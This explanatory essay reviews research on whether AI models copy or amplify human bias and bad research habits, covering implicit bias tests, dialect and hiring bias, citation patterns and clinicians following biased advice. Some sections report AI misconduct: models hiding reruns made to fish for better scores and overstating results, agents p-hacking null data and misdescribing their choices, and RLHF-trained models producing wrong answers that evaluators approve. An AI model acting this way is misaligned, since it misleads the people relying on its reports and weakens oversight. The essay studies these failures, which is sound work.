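Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) began *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* with tests that GPT-4 passed. One test included questions such as which of two unemployed people, one Black and one white, hadn't worked hard enough to keep their job. In 98% of cases, GPT-4 correctly answered that there wasn't enough information to tell.

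The researchers then adapted the implicit association test for language models. They gave a model a list of words and asked it to write one of two names or group labels after each. With the names Julia and Ben, the score is:

bias = share of Julia's words that are about home + share of Ben's words that are about work − 1

A score of 1 means every choice follows the stereotype, and 0 means no preference. When the labels were "black" and "white", GPT-4 paired all eight unpleasant words with "black" and all eight pleasant words with "white".

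Across eight models, Bai and colleagues found bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes they tested. Apsel and Jones (2026) report in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* that the version published in 2025 gives the number as 15. Some results showed the opposite bias, such as models favouring gay people. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) used the same method and found that models showed no bias when asked directly but usually paired negative words with transgender people.

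Besides having the models pair words, Bai and colleagues had them make decisions about people. In one task, a model wrote short profiles of a Black candidate and a white candidate, then said which should apply for an executive job and which for a secretarial one. GPT-4 more often suggested the white candidate for the executive job. The decisions were less biased than the word pairings, but the two biases were related. When GPT-4 did both tasks in one conversation, a one-point higher word-pairing score was associated with about 2.7 times the odds of a discriminatory decision.

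These tasks force the model to give one person the better option. GPT-4 was less biased when it answered about one person at a time, and it recommended science to female students 91% of the time.

Comparing texts side by side also increases models' dialect bias. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The models rated African American English less favourably even when they saw the tweets separately. Showing the tweets together increased this bias, by an average of 52% for DeepSeek-V3. Employers often rank candidates against each other, so a test that shows a model one person at a time could underestimate the bias.

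### Does post-training only hide the bias?

The usual explanation is that post-training teaches a model what is acceptable to say about a group but leaves in place the associations it learned in pretraining, which still influence its decisions. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that this happens because people recognise open racism and remove it from training data or rate it badly, but are much less likely to notice prejudice that never mentions race.

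If this explanation is right, post-training should reduce stated bias and leave bias in decisions about the same. The comparison of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 fits this prediction, although those models may differ in other ways. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) more cleanly compared the pretrained and post-trained versions of Llama 3 70B. Post-training cut biased answers to direct questions from 49.6% to 8.1%. But it raised the share of word pairings that linked "black" with negative words, guilt or weapons from 64.1% to 91.4%, where 50% would mean no preference.

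Researchers found a likely reason in the internal activity of a smaller Llama 3 model. "Black" and "white" can mean races or colours. The pretrained version represented both meanings about equally, while the post-trained version mostly represented colours. When the researchers replaced this activity with activity from a prompt about race, stereotyped pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. They conclude that the model's safeguards aren't triggered because it doesn't represent the question as being about race.

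Part of this result may have nothing to do with Black people, since the model may be reading "black" as a colour when it pairs the word with "revolver". When the test used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the post-trained model linked the Black names with negative things only 38.5% of the time, less than chance. The pretrained version's 49.6% on direct questions looks like guessing. That version may have been bad at following instructions, in which case post-training could have revealed an existing association instead of strengthening it.

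None of this explains the dialect results, since those tests didn't use the words "black" and "white". Models might also have learned from research papers how people behave in bias tests. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, found that GPT-4o and Qwen followed other people's reported behaviour even when it clearly didn't reflect what those people preferred. They warn that papers about bias can become self-fulfilling prophecies for models. Bai and colleagues reduced this risk in some of their tests by generating new word lists, though a model might still recognise familiar themes.

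If the usual explanation is right and safeguards respond to explicit mentions of race, naming the group should reduce the bias. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, found some support for this in two small models, which refused more requests when the user claimed to be Black but almost none when the request imitated African American English. But Kondapally and colleagues found that labelling the dialect of each tweet in side-by-side comparisons made DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model more biased.

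Apsel and Jones provide better evidence that a model can contain both a stereotype and a value that opposes it. They gave the word test to models with and without step-by-step reasoning:

| Models compared | Average bias without reasoning | Average bias with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

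The Claude result is the more convincing of the two large drops because the researchers used the same model both times. Reasoning had no significant effect on associations unrelated to social groups, such as the tendency to pair "cause" with unpleasant words, so it probably doesn't weaken associations in general. It may let some models apply the values they learned in post-training, or it may just help them detect the bias test.

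A follow-up question can have a similar effect. In an example from *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT completed the word test and immediately pointed out the bias in its answers when asked whether it could be wrong. But GPT-4 mostly missed its own biases when Bai and colleagues asked it to check its responses.

### Do models exaggerate the stereotypes they learn?

Hofmann and colleagues found that models' stereotypes of dialect speakers were more negative than any human stereotypes of African Americans that researchers had recorded. Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji cite this as evidence that models amplify human prejudice. But the people surveyed were describing a named group, and some may have hidden their opinions, while the models were judging tweets. Asking people to judge the same tweets would be a fairer comparison, though even that wouldn't show what was in the training data.

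Age is easier to check because official statistics record it. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) found no systematic age difference between men and women in the US workforce, but online images show women as younger. Female celebrities were on average 6.5 years younger than male ones in pictures from the film website IMDb, and 3.3 years younger on Wikipedia. In production and service jobs, women were older than men in every census year the researchers examined, but Google's images showed the men as older.

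When asked to write 34,560 CVs for applicants with male or female names, GPT-4o mini made the women on average 1.6 years younger than the men, with about 11 months less relevant experience. It then scored the CVs and gave older applicants higher marks. Age helped men more than women, but young women scored higher than young men.

The researchers say that ChatGPT amplifies the bias. It does compared with the census, which shows no systematic age gap, but that doesn't show that ChatGPT exaggerated the bias in its training data. The age gap in the CVs is smaller than those in the celebrity pictures. The CVs can't be compared directly with the online text the researchers studied, because there they measured how strongly the text linked women with youth, not the gap in years.

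Whether a model seems to amplify bias can depend on the baseline. In *Demographic Disparities in AI-Generated Versus Search-Engine-Sourced Images of Ophthalmologists*, men made up 69% of the eye doctors in AI-generated pictures, 73% of those in the US workforce and 64% of those in search results. The AI pictures were less skewed than the profession but more skewed than the search results. *Gender bias in machine learning* reports that women slightly outnumber men in technical and associate professional jobs, but that the texts it analysed mentioned 1.43 men in such jobs for every woman. A model that copied those texts exactly would seem to amplify bias if a researcher compared it only with the workforce.

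Models also differ from each other. *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership* compared pictures from three image generators with the real share of men in four jobs at US hospitals:

| Job | Real share of men | DALL-E | Midjourney | Imagen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 73% | 100% | 96% | 68% |
| Chief financial officer | 65% | 100% | 84% | 42% |
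| Chief medical officer | 86% | 100% | 91% | 53% |
| Chief nursing officer | 9% | 46% | 7% | 38% |

Midjourney's pictures exaggerated the majority gender's share in every job, as sharpening would. DALL-E's pictures of nursing officers don't fit that pattern, because sharpening should have made men even rarer. Imagen's pictures were closer to an even split between men and women than the real workforce in all four jobs.

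There is better experimental evidence that people adopt bias from machines, including the hiring experiment in which people followed a biased system's recommendations. Guilbeault and colleagues found a similar effect with image search when they asked 459 people to search Google for pictures and estimate the average age of workers in various occupations. After choosing a picture of a woman in an occupation, people estimated an average age 1.75 years lower than people who had searched for unrelated things did, and after choosing a picture of a man, 0.64 years higher.

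### Bias against invented groups

*Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could develop a bias that wasn't in their training data. A model played a consultant who filled 40 jobs in an imaginary city. For each job, it chose among applicants from four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki, and then learned whether the hire had succeeded. Every applicant had a 90% chance of success in every job, but the model didn't know this.

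There were four types of job, represented by doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors. The segregation scale runs from 0, where each group's jobs are spread evenly across the four types, to 2, where each group gets only one type. Random hiring scores about 0.25 rather than 0 because each group gets only around ten jobs, too few to divide evenly every time. People scored 0.84, the leading models of the time averaged 1.39, and OpenAI's o3 scored 1.83.

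As with the police patrols, the model learns only about the choices it makes. If a Tufa does well as a doctor, the model tends to choose another Tufa for the next similar job. This doesn't reduce its success rate, since every choice has the same chance of success. When the researchers lowered that chance to 10%, segregation generally fell. Asking the model to aim for diversity as well as successful hires reduced segregation most reliably.

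Old data can't explain why a model gives the Weki janitor jobs, and the groups usually ended up in different jobs from one game to the next. But the habit of sticking with whatever worked first could come from human text, since people in the same game do it too. When Claude Sonnet 4 answered without reasoning, its job assignments changed much less between games, so it may have had a fixed preference for certain names or positions in the list.

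### Are newer models more biased?

Wu and colleagues found more segregation in newer and larger models. Claude Sonnet 4's score was more than eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku. This finding supports Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, but it concerns invented groups. Marin-Llobet and colleagues' other evidence includes results from Hofmann and colleagues and from Bai and colleagues, which mainly compare larger models with smaller ones. In Bai and colleagues' tests, larger models made more stereotyped word pairings, but their decisions were no more biased.

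Hiring tests have found different biases in models released in different years. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) reports that two 2024 studies found language models treated applicants differently by race and gender. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models with more than 24,000 paired job postings each. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, favoured white applicants by 2.12 percentage points and men by 1.92 points. By 2024, OpenAI's models favoured Black applicants by 0.61 points, and by 2026 they showed no racial gap. Models released since 2024 either favoured women or showed no gender gap.

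GPT-3.5's racial gap is almost the same as the roughly 2.1-point gap that Kline, Rose and Walters found among large US employers in 2022, in the field experiment whose method this study used. This looks more like copying human bias than amplifying it. The later reversal is also unfair to applicants, but it is hard to reconcile with a bias against Black people and women that grows with every generation of models.

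These results are compatible with the others because the tests measure different things. The hiring study measured how often applicants from each group got a callback, while Bai and colleagues made models divide a good job and a worse one between two people. Changing the names on CVs is also a well-known test of discrimination, so developers have had more reason to correct bias there than to look for prejudice against a dialect.

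The dialect studies from 2026 can't show whether that prejudice has faded too, because they tested older models. Kondapally and colleagues used Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model, and Apsel and Jones's word tests included no models released after 2025. Only the hiring study included a model released in 2026.

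## Does AI repeat the bad habits of published research and engineering documents?

Researchers' bad habits include overstating what a study found and reporting only the analysis that worked. Language models learn from their papers and now do some of the same work. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites a survey from early 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists and 39% of economists said they regularly used coding agents.

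Some of these habits are easier to check than prejudice because the original documents are on record. A researcher can compare a model's summary with the paper it summarises, or the references a model gives for a paper with the ones in the published version.

### Overstated conclusions

Suppose a trial finds that a drug helped 200 middle-aged patients over six months. A summary that says only "the drug works" overgeneralises, because it leaves out which patients were studied and for how long. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for this error in 4,900 summaries by ten models. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B drew broader conclusions than the original text in 26% to 73% of cases. Most models overgeneralised even when the prompt asked for accuracy, and newer models tended to do worse. The odds of a broad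 generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people.

The models overstated findings more than their source documents did, and more than human summarisers did. This is good evidence of a skew, but it doesn't show the cause. Press releases and news stories often drop the limits on a finding, so the models could have learned to do the same from them. Human raters may also prefer short, confident summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest lowering the temperature as a possible remedy, but that would help only if the model is already more likely to produce the careful wording than the overstated one.

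Models also overstate their own results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way of training a language model. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. Epoch AI compared their methods with a recent human-invented method that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how slowly it ran. Fable 5's method did not help.

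Both write-ups implied success. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely, and their working records show that both recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described the new methods in detail, though the methods had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them.

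Readers of machine-learning papers will recognise these habits, but the test doesn't show that AI copied or amplified them, because it had no human write-ups for comparison. Another likely cause is post-training with automatic rewards, which can teach a model to get a high score without doing the task properly, even if it has never read a misleading paper. This is called reward hacking, and Owen and Bye think it probably explains the reruns.

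### Searching for a significant result

Fable 5's reruns resemble an older practice called p-hacking. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there is no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05, so a single test of a treatment that does nothing has a 5% chance of a false positive. For 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one is:

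1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

A researcher who runs all 20 tests and reports only the best one will therefore get a publishable result 64% of the time. Readers see one test with a p-value below 0.05 and can't know about the other 19.

Gunsilius and colleagues tested whether coding agents repeat the bad habits of published research. They simulated 100 trials of a job-support programme that had no effect on anything, each with 2,000 participants. The agents had to give a team "one compelling, defensible finding" to motivate its next study. The pressure was fairly mild, and the prompt also told them to discuss how the finding was exploratory. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result in 98% of the trials, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 54%.

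The data contained nine outcomes, such as earnings and health, each measured twice. If these 18 measures were independent, testing every one would produce a false positive about 60% of the time. GPT-6-Luna must have searched more widely than that. It could also choose which participants to include and which other factors to adjust for, which gave it many more analyses to try. It reported significant effects about as often on data from three real economics studies, doing so in 97% of cases although the researchers had shuffled or invented the treatment.

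Researchers can rerun an AI agent to see what it would have reported if the numbers had come out differently, which they can't do with a human. Gunsilius and colleagues ran an agent's chosen analysis on random subsets of the data. They split these into favourable subsets, where the analysis looked at least as significant as it had originally, and unfavourable ones, where it looked weaker. They then gave the subsets to fresh copies of the agent and, for each group, counted how often the copies chose the original analysis. If the results had no influence on the choice, the two rates would be equal. On the simulated trials, GPT-6-Luna chose its original analysis for 10.1% of the favourable subsets and 0.3% of the unfavourable ones.

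The two rates also give a corrected p-value. If p is the original value, a is the rate for favourable subsets and b is the rate for the rest, then:

corrected p = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

In one example, the prompt came from a pro-immigration think tank that wanted the "most compelling finding" on immigration and support for welfare. GPT-6-Luna ran the same analysis on six survey questions and picked the one with "the clearest negative estimate" (p = 0.012), even though a pro-immigration think tank would probably not have wanted a negative result. The correction leaves the p-value unchanged when a equals b. Here a was 15.8% and b was 6.4%, so the corrected p-value is 0.030, which is weaker evidence but still significant.

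In the simulated trials, the correction reduced false positives from 98% to 5.1%. It needs hundreds of agent runs for each result and misses some real effects. When the researchers gave the programme a modest real effect on employment, their test detected it 49.5% of the time, compared with 78.8% for a test chosen in advance.

The agents' own accounts did not reliably describe what they had done. In the immigration example, GPT-6-Luna wrote that trying the other survey questions was "not a result-driven decision", then chose the question by its result. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did better on data from a well-known study of the minimum wage. It declined to lead with the most significant of about 30 results because that would overstate the evidence, and its choices showed no sign of selection. But the same model reported a significant effect in 74% of the trials where no effect existed, so it could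 recognise the bad practice but did not reliably avoid it.

### What agents do without pressure

These experiments had no human researchers in them, so they can't show whether agents p-hack more than people do. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, did have a human comparison. In an earlier project, 73 research teams had used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces support for social policy. Alizadeh and colleagues gave the task to two agents, 20 times each, with a neutral prompt, and compared their estimates with those of 20 of the human teams:

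| Who did the analysis | Significant negative effect | No significant effect | Significant positive effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human teams | 22.1% | 58.5% | 19.4% |
| Claude Code | 19.3% | 76.8% | 3.8% |
| Codex | 23.4% | 60.8% | 15.8% |

Codex's estimates were statistically significant about as often as people's, and Claude Code's were significant less often. Claude Code ran nearly three times as many analyses as Codex, which gave it more chances to find a significant result, but it concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in only 10% of its runs. These results show no amplification and little sign of p-hacking.

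When the researchers told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share rose to 90%. Its estimates barely changed, but it stopped applying a rule for turning them into a verdict, so it could choose among them. Anyone who checked only the estimates would have missed this.

Politics had also influenced the human teams in the original project. Those with anti-immigration views tended to choose methods that produced more negative estimates. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) found that agents assigned such views did something similar. Gunsilius and colleagues reproduced this with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In their test, 13 of 18 "anti-immigration" agents found a significant negative effect, and 9 of 19 "pro-immigration" agents found a significant positive one. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its assigned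 view. Alizadeh and colleagues also found that an assigned view changed the agents' methods but not their overall estimates or verdicts.

The evidence therefore shows that agents will p-hack when someone wants a striking result, but not that they learned to do so from published papers. Journal articles rarely describe discarded analyses, so they give agents few examples of the process to copy. An agent that has learned to satisfy requests could start p-hacking without having seen an example, because trying many analyses is the easiest way to find a compelling result in data with no real effect.

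### Citing what everyone else cites

Well-known papers attract citations partly because they are already well known, which sociologists call the Matthew effect. Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues tested whether language models share this bias in *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*. They removed the references from leading AI conference papers and had models suggest, from memory, what belonged in each place. The suggestions resembled the original references in many ways but favoured highly cited papers more strongly. *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (2025) found the same preference in a much larger test, in which GPT-4o suggested about 275,000 references for 10,000 papers from many fields.

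This is the clearest case of amplification among the habits in this section, because the researchers compared models and people on the same task, and the human references are the kind of text that the models learned from. The likely cause is that a paper with 5,000 citations appears in thousands of training documents, so a model recalls it more easily than a paper with five.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, extended the comparison to six models and 1,746 papers on language technology. They hid sentences that contained citations and had each model write replacements. The models cited popular and older papers too often, particularly in passages contrasting a paper with other work, where the human authors tended to cite recent, little-known papers. The models were also less critical of the work they cited. Human authors often cite their collaborators and their collaborators'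 collaborators, especially for support, but the models reduced this habit by citing more distant researchers.

With a search tool, a model no longer depends on memory to find papers, but its citations may still be biased towards certain ones. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models 30 papers at a time and let them cite at most ten. The titles and abstracts were real, but the researchers invented the authors, shuffled the publication dates and hid the citation counts. All 11 models still concentrated their citations on the same papers. The most cited tenth received between 23% and 30% of the citations, compared with 15.6% under random choice. Models from different companies favoured nearly the same papers, so mixing them removed less than half of the excess over random choice.

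Eight experts who did part of the same task showed no comparable preference, although one of them did most of the work. It's unclear whether the models absorbed researchers' opinions about which papers matter, favor a certain kind of abstract, or were responding to something else. Since the experts didn't share the preference, this looks less like copying people than the results for references from memory do.

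Retracted papers are a harder test because citing one can pass on a false result. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (2025), Thelwall and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to assess the quality of 217 papers that had been retracted or had other serious problems, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. When the researchers asked about 61 claims from retracted papers, the model called them true or probably true about two-thirds of the time.

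GPT-4o mini had learned the false claims from somewhere, so this is good evidence of inherited error. A retraction notice is one short document, while hundreds of others may cite the original paper. Researchers also go on citing retracted work, but this test didn't measure how often, so it can't show whether models are worse than people. GPT-4o mini is also a small model from 2024, and it had no search tool, which might have found the notices.

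### Safety arguments that match a weak example

Engineers who build aircraft, nuclear plants and other dangerous systems often have to write a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough to use, with evidence for each claim. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025), both at NASA, reviewed 14 works on using language models to produce or assess such arguments. They concluded that none of the studies had shown that this works.

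Some of the studies tested models only on the notation used in safety cases, which a model can learn from a manual. Six tested whether a model could reproduce part of a human-written argument or its defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail. In one test, a model received 58 claims from an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, and its answers completely matched more than half of the published defeaters.

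A match like this proves little. The examples came from papers published before the models' training data ended, so a model may have been repeating what it had read. They were also small academic examples that left out much of what real certification requires, so a model could score well by leaving out the same things. Suppose a published argument for a drone lists nine hazards but overlooks a tenth, the loss of its satellite signal. A model that repeats the nine scores 100%, while one that also finds the tenth gets no credit for it, and a strict grader might even mark it as a mistake.

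Graydon and Lehman reasonably expect language models to replicate problems in their training data, but none of the 14 works measured this, so neither copying nor amplification has been shown for safety arguments. Graydon and Lehman also point out that if a model has absorbed useful patterns of argument, engineers could get the same patterns from a checklist, without reading a model's draft that might narrow what they look for.

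Newer work has the same problem with reference examples. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (Ikhwantri and Marijan, 2026) compares safety and security arguments written by GPT-4o with human ones in two collections. The first has 32 AI-written arguments and two human ones, and the second has 185 and five. By the paper's measure, GPT-4o recovered 99% of the human elements in the first collection and 75% in the second, but did much worse at linking claims to the right support.

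Even the 99% score is doubtful, because the measure pairs each human element with a different AI element and the paper describes no minimum similarity for a pair. The AI arguments in the first collection were longer than the human ones, so nearly every human element would be paired regardless of its content. In the second collection, the AI arguments had about 71% as many elements as the human ones, which is close to the 75% score. The average similarity between the texts was very low in both collections.

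Comparing two models with each other has its own weakness. In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, Bloomfield (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini list possible defeaters for the same project and used the overlap to guess how many exist. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by tagging one catch and seeing how many tagged fish turn up in the next:

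estimated total = (length of list 1 × length of list 2) / number on both lists

The two models each listed about 40 defeaters, and the overlap between the lists gave an estimate of roughly 70 in total. The formula assumes that the lists are independent, but Bloomfield notes that lists from models with similar training data are not. If both models find the familiar problems and miss the unusual ones, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. Neither model found the defeater that Bloomfield considered most important, though they did find its general type.

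### When AI finds the errors

The same systems can also expose mistakes that people have passed on for years. Alizadeh and colleagues asked their agents to reproduce 72 published results from a 2014 study of immigration and welfare. When the agents had the original code, they reproduced the results exactly, except for one mark that never matched. The paper had printed two significance stars beside a result when its own statistics justified only one. Without the code, the agents rarely matched the exact numbers, mostly because the paper hadn't explained several decisions about how to handle the data, which is another common bad habit in research.

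Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, in *To Err Is Human* (2025), used a checker based on GPT-5 to search for mistakes on a larger scale, in peer-reviewed papers from leading AI conferences and journals. They limited it to errors with a definite answer, such as a wrong formula or a table that contradicts the text. Human experts examined 316 of the suspected mistakes and confirmed 263.

The most thorough example comes from mathematics. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries, and its human proof is about 15,000 pages long. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company Axiom Math describes how its staff and dozens of AI agents took 24 days to turn this proof into one that a computer can check. They found errors in the published arguments, though most were minor.

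The agents had presumably learned from papers that contained those errors, but they couldn't simply repeat them. In a formal proof, a small program checks that every step follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. It rejects a published step that doesn't follow, however many mathematicians have cited it. People still have to check that the definitions and the final statement mean what they are supposed to, but that is far less to read than 15,000 pages.

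No program checks whether a literature review is correct. Its author decides which studies to trust, how far their results apply and what to leave out. An AI reviewer can compare one paper with others, but the comparison won't reveal an error if the whole field overstates its findings or cites the same retracted study. A computer can check part of a published analysis by confirming that the code gives the published number, but it can't confirm that the authors had good reasons for choosing that analysis.

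An AI's judgment of published research can also depend on how the prompt is worded. *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (2026) reports an experiment in which Codex judged whether published social science results could be reproduced. When the prompt encouraged it to confirm the results, its accuracy rose from 62% to 74% on studies that could be reproduced, but fell from 90% to 60% on studies that couldn't. The prompt seems to have made Codex more likely to call a result reproducible, whether or not it was.

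## Why are inherited errors harder to notice than other AI errors?

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 cases, and its accepted practice gave the wrong answer in 100 of them without anyone realising. The hospital tests AI systems against the recorded answers, including the 100 wrong ones. A system that copies the practice matches all 1,000 records and scores 100%, but it is right in only 900 cases. Another system corrects 80 of the 100 mistakes and otherwise follows the practice. It is right in 980 cases but scores only 92%, because its 80 corrections count as errors.

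A third system copies the practice too, but also makes 50 random slips in the other 900 cases:

| System | Score on the test | Cases it gets right |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the practice | 100% | 90% |
| Corrects 80 of the 100 mistakes | 92% | 98% |
| Copies the practice and makes 50 slips | 95% | 85% |

The test catches all 50 slips and none of the inherited errors, so the worst system scores higher than the best one.

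Someone who reviewed the 80 cases where the second system disagreed with the records might discover that the system was right. The first system never disagrees with the records, so there are no such cases to review. The hospital would rank the systems correctly if it compared their answers with what later happened to the patients, instead of with what its doctors had decided.

### What reviewers look for

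A reviewer who reads an AI's answers, rather than just seeing its score, can spot many errors because they look odd. An invented reference leads to no paper, and an invented birthday changes when someone asks again. An inherited error is harder to notice because it usually looks like what a person in the field would have written. For example, a kidney function estimate adjusted for race looked normal until 2021 because the adjustment was standard practice.

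Inherited errors are harder to notice because the reviewer has often learned the same habit as the model. If a radiologist uses the old arthritis scale to check a model that learned from it, the two will mostly agree, and the radiologist may conclude that the model is reliable. Extra time helps a reviewer find slips, but someone who believes in a practice will approve an answer that follows it, however long they study it. Reviewers can also miss prejudice in answers that never mention a group, such as the bias against dialect speakers.

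Fluent text can also hide disagreement among sources. Suppose a doctor looks up a dose and finds six web pages with an outdated figure and four with the current one. The doctor can see that the figures differ and check which pages are newer. A language model that learned from the same pages may state the outdated dose in one confident sentence, and its reader can't tell whether the sources were split or unanimous. Asking the model if its sources disagree may help. In Jang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o accurately described a 70/30 split but couldn't reproduce it in its answers.

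These are good reasons to expect reviewers to miss more inherited errors than slips. Proving this would require an experiment that counts how many errors of each kind reviewers catch. The closest evidence comes from trials in which an AI system gave professionals wrong advice.

### Clinicians who follow biased advice

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 US clinicians to work out why patients had acute respiratory failure. The clinicians saw each patient's symptoms, test results and chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. They were 73% accurate on two cases without AI.

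They then saw six cases with an AI model's predictions. For three of these the model was reasonably accurate, and for the other three the researchers had deliberately trained it to be biased. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over, according to Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Half the clinicians also saw an explanation, a heat map marking the parts of the X-ray that the model had relied on. The table shows how their accuracy changed from the 73% baseline:

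| AI model | Without heat map | With heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps made little difference to the harm from biased predictions, and the small improvement could be due to chance. But the study doesn't rule out a benefit of up to about 7 points.

Some heat maps showed that the model was relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But a heat map shows only which parts of an image a model used, and a clinician still has to work out why that is a problem. Heat maps may also add little when the model's predictions are already good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. An AI's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a similar kind of visual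 explanation raised it to 88.5%, not a significant improvement.

Jabbour and colleagues planted these biases, so the clinicians hadn't learned them from the same source as the model. Wiens, one of the researchers, gave Malcom and Smith a more realistic example. If doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women, a model trained on their records could learn that women are at lower risk. The clinicians who check such a model may have trained in the same hospitals, which would give them even less reason to object to its predictions.

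Explanations in words may work better than heat maps. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested several kinds with 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 real cases (*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*). Step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice, according to *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*. A radiologist can check each step of an argument and may find the faulty one, but this is less likely to work if most radiologists believe that step.

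Training in how to use AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on AI and could choose whether to consult GPT-4o about six invented cases. About 70% did. NEJM Clinician reports that those who received advice with serious planted errors did significantly worse than those who received advice without errors.

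Most of the errors planted in these trials were ones a competent doctor should have been able to reject, but professionals often followed them anyway. They seem unlikely to do better with errors that match their own training, though no trial here compared the two kinds of error directly.

### How training on ratings selects errors

Post-training can make the remaining errors harder to find, because raters can only penalise errors they notice. Suppose a model makes 60 slips and 40 inherited errors in 1,000 answers. Raters notice 90% of the slips and 10% of the inherited errors, and training removes every error they notice. This leaves 6 slips and 36 inherited errors.

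The model now makes 42 errors instead of 100, but 86% of the remaining errors are inherited. A new reviewer with the same detection rates would have caught 58 of the original 100 errors, but would catch only about 9 of the remaining 42, or 21%. A reviewer with exactly the same blind spots as the raters would catch almost none of them.

In this example the model hasn't learned to deceive anyone. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) made the stronger claim that training on ratings teaches models to make wrong answers more convincing. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual method of training on ratings.) They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. Forty-five people then judged whether the outputs were correct, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

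The researchers didn't use live ratings for the training itself. For the stories, they used two reward models that imitated human judgements. For the programs, they rewarded any that passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had checked each program with only two or three simple tests of their own. The table shows how often people approved outputs that were wrong:

| Task | Before this training | After |
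|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model made for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People's overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs were hardly more correct than before. The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they weren't being lazy.

The programs are the clearest example of how training for approval can favor errors that evaluators miss. Before training, wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, they could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests. They were also harder to read and had fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

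The story results are much less reliable. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, ICLR Blogposts) reports serious flaws in the setup. The training code cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of examples lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward models were never given the stories, so they could score an argument only on whether it sounded right.

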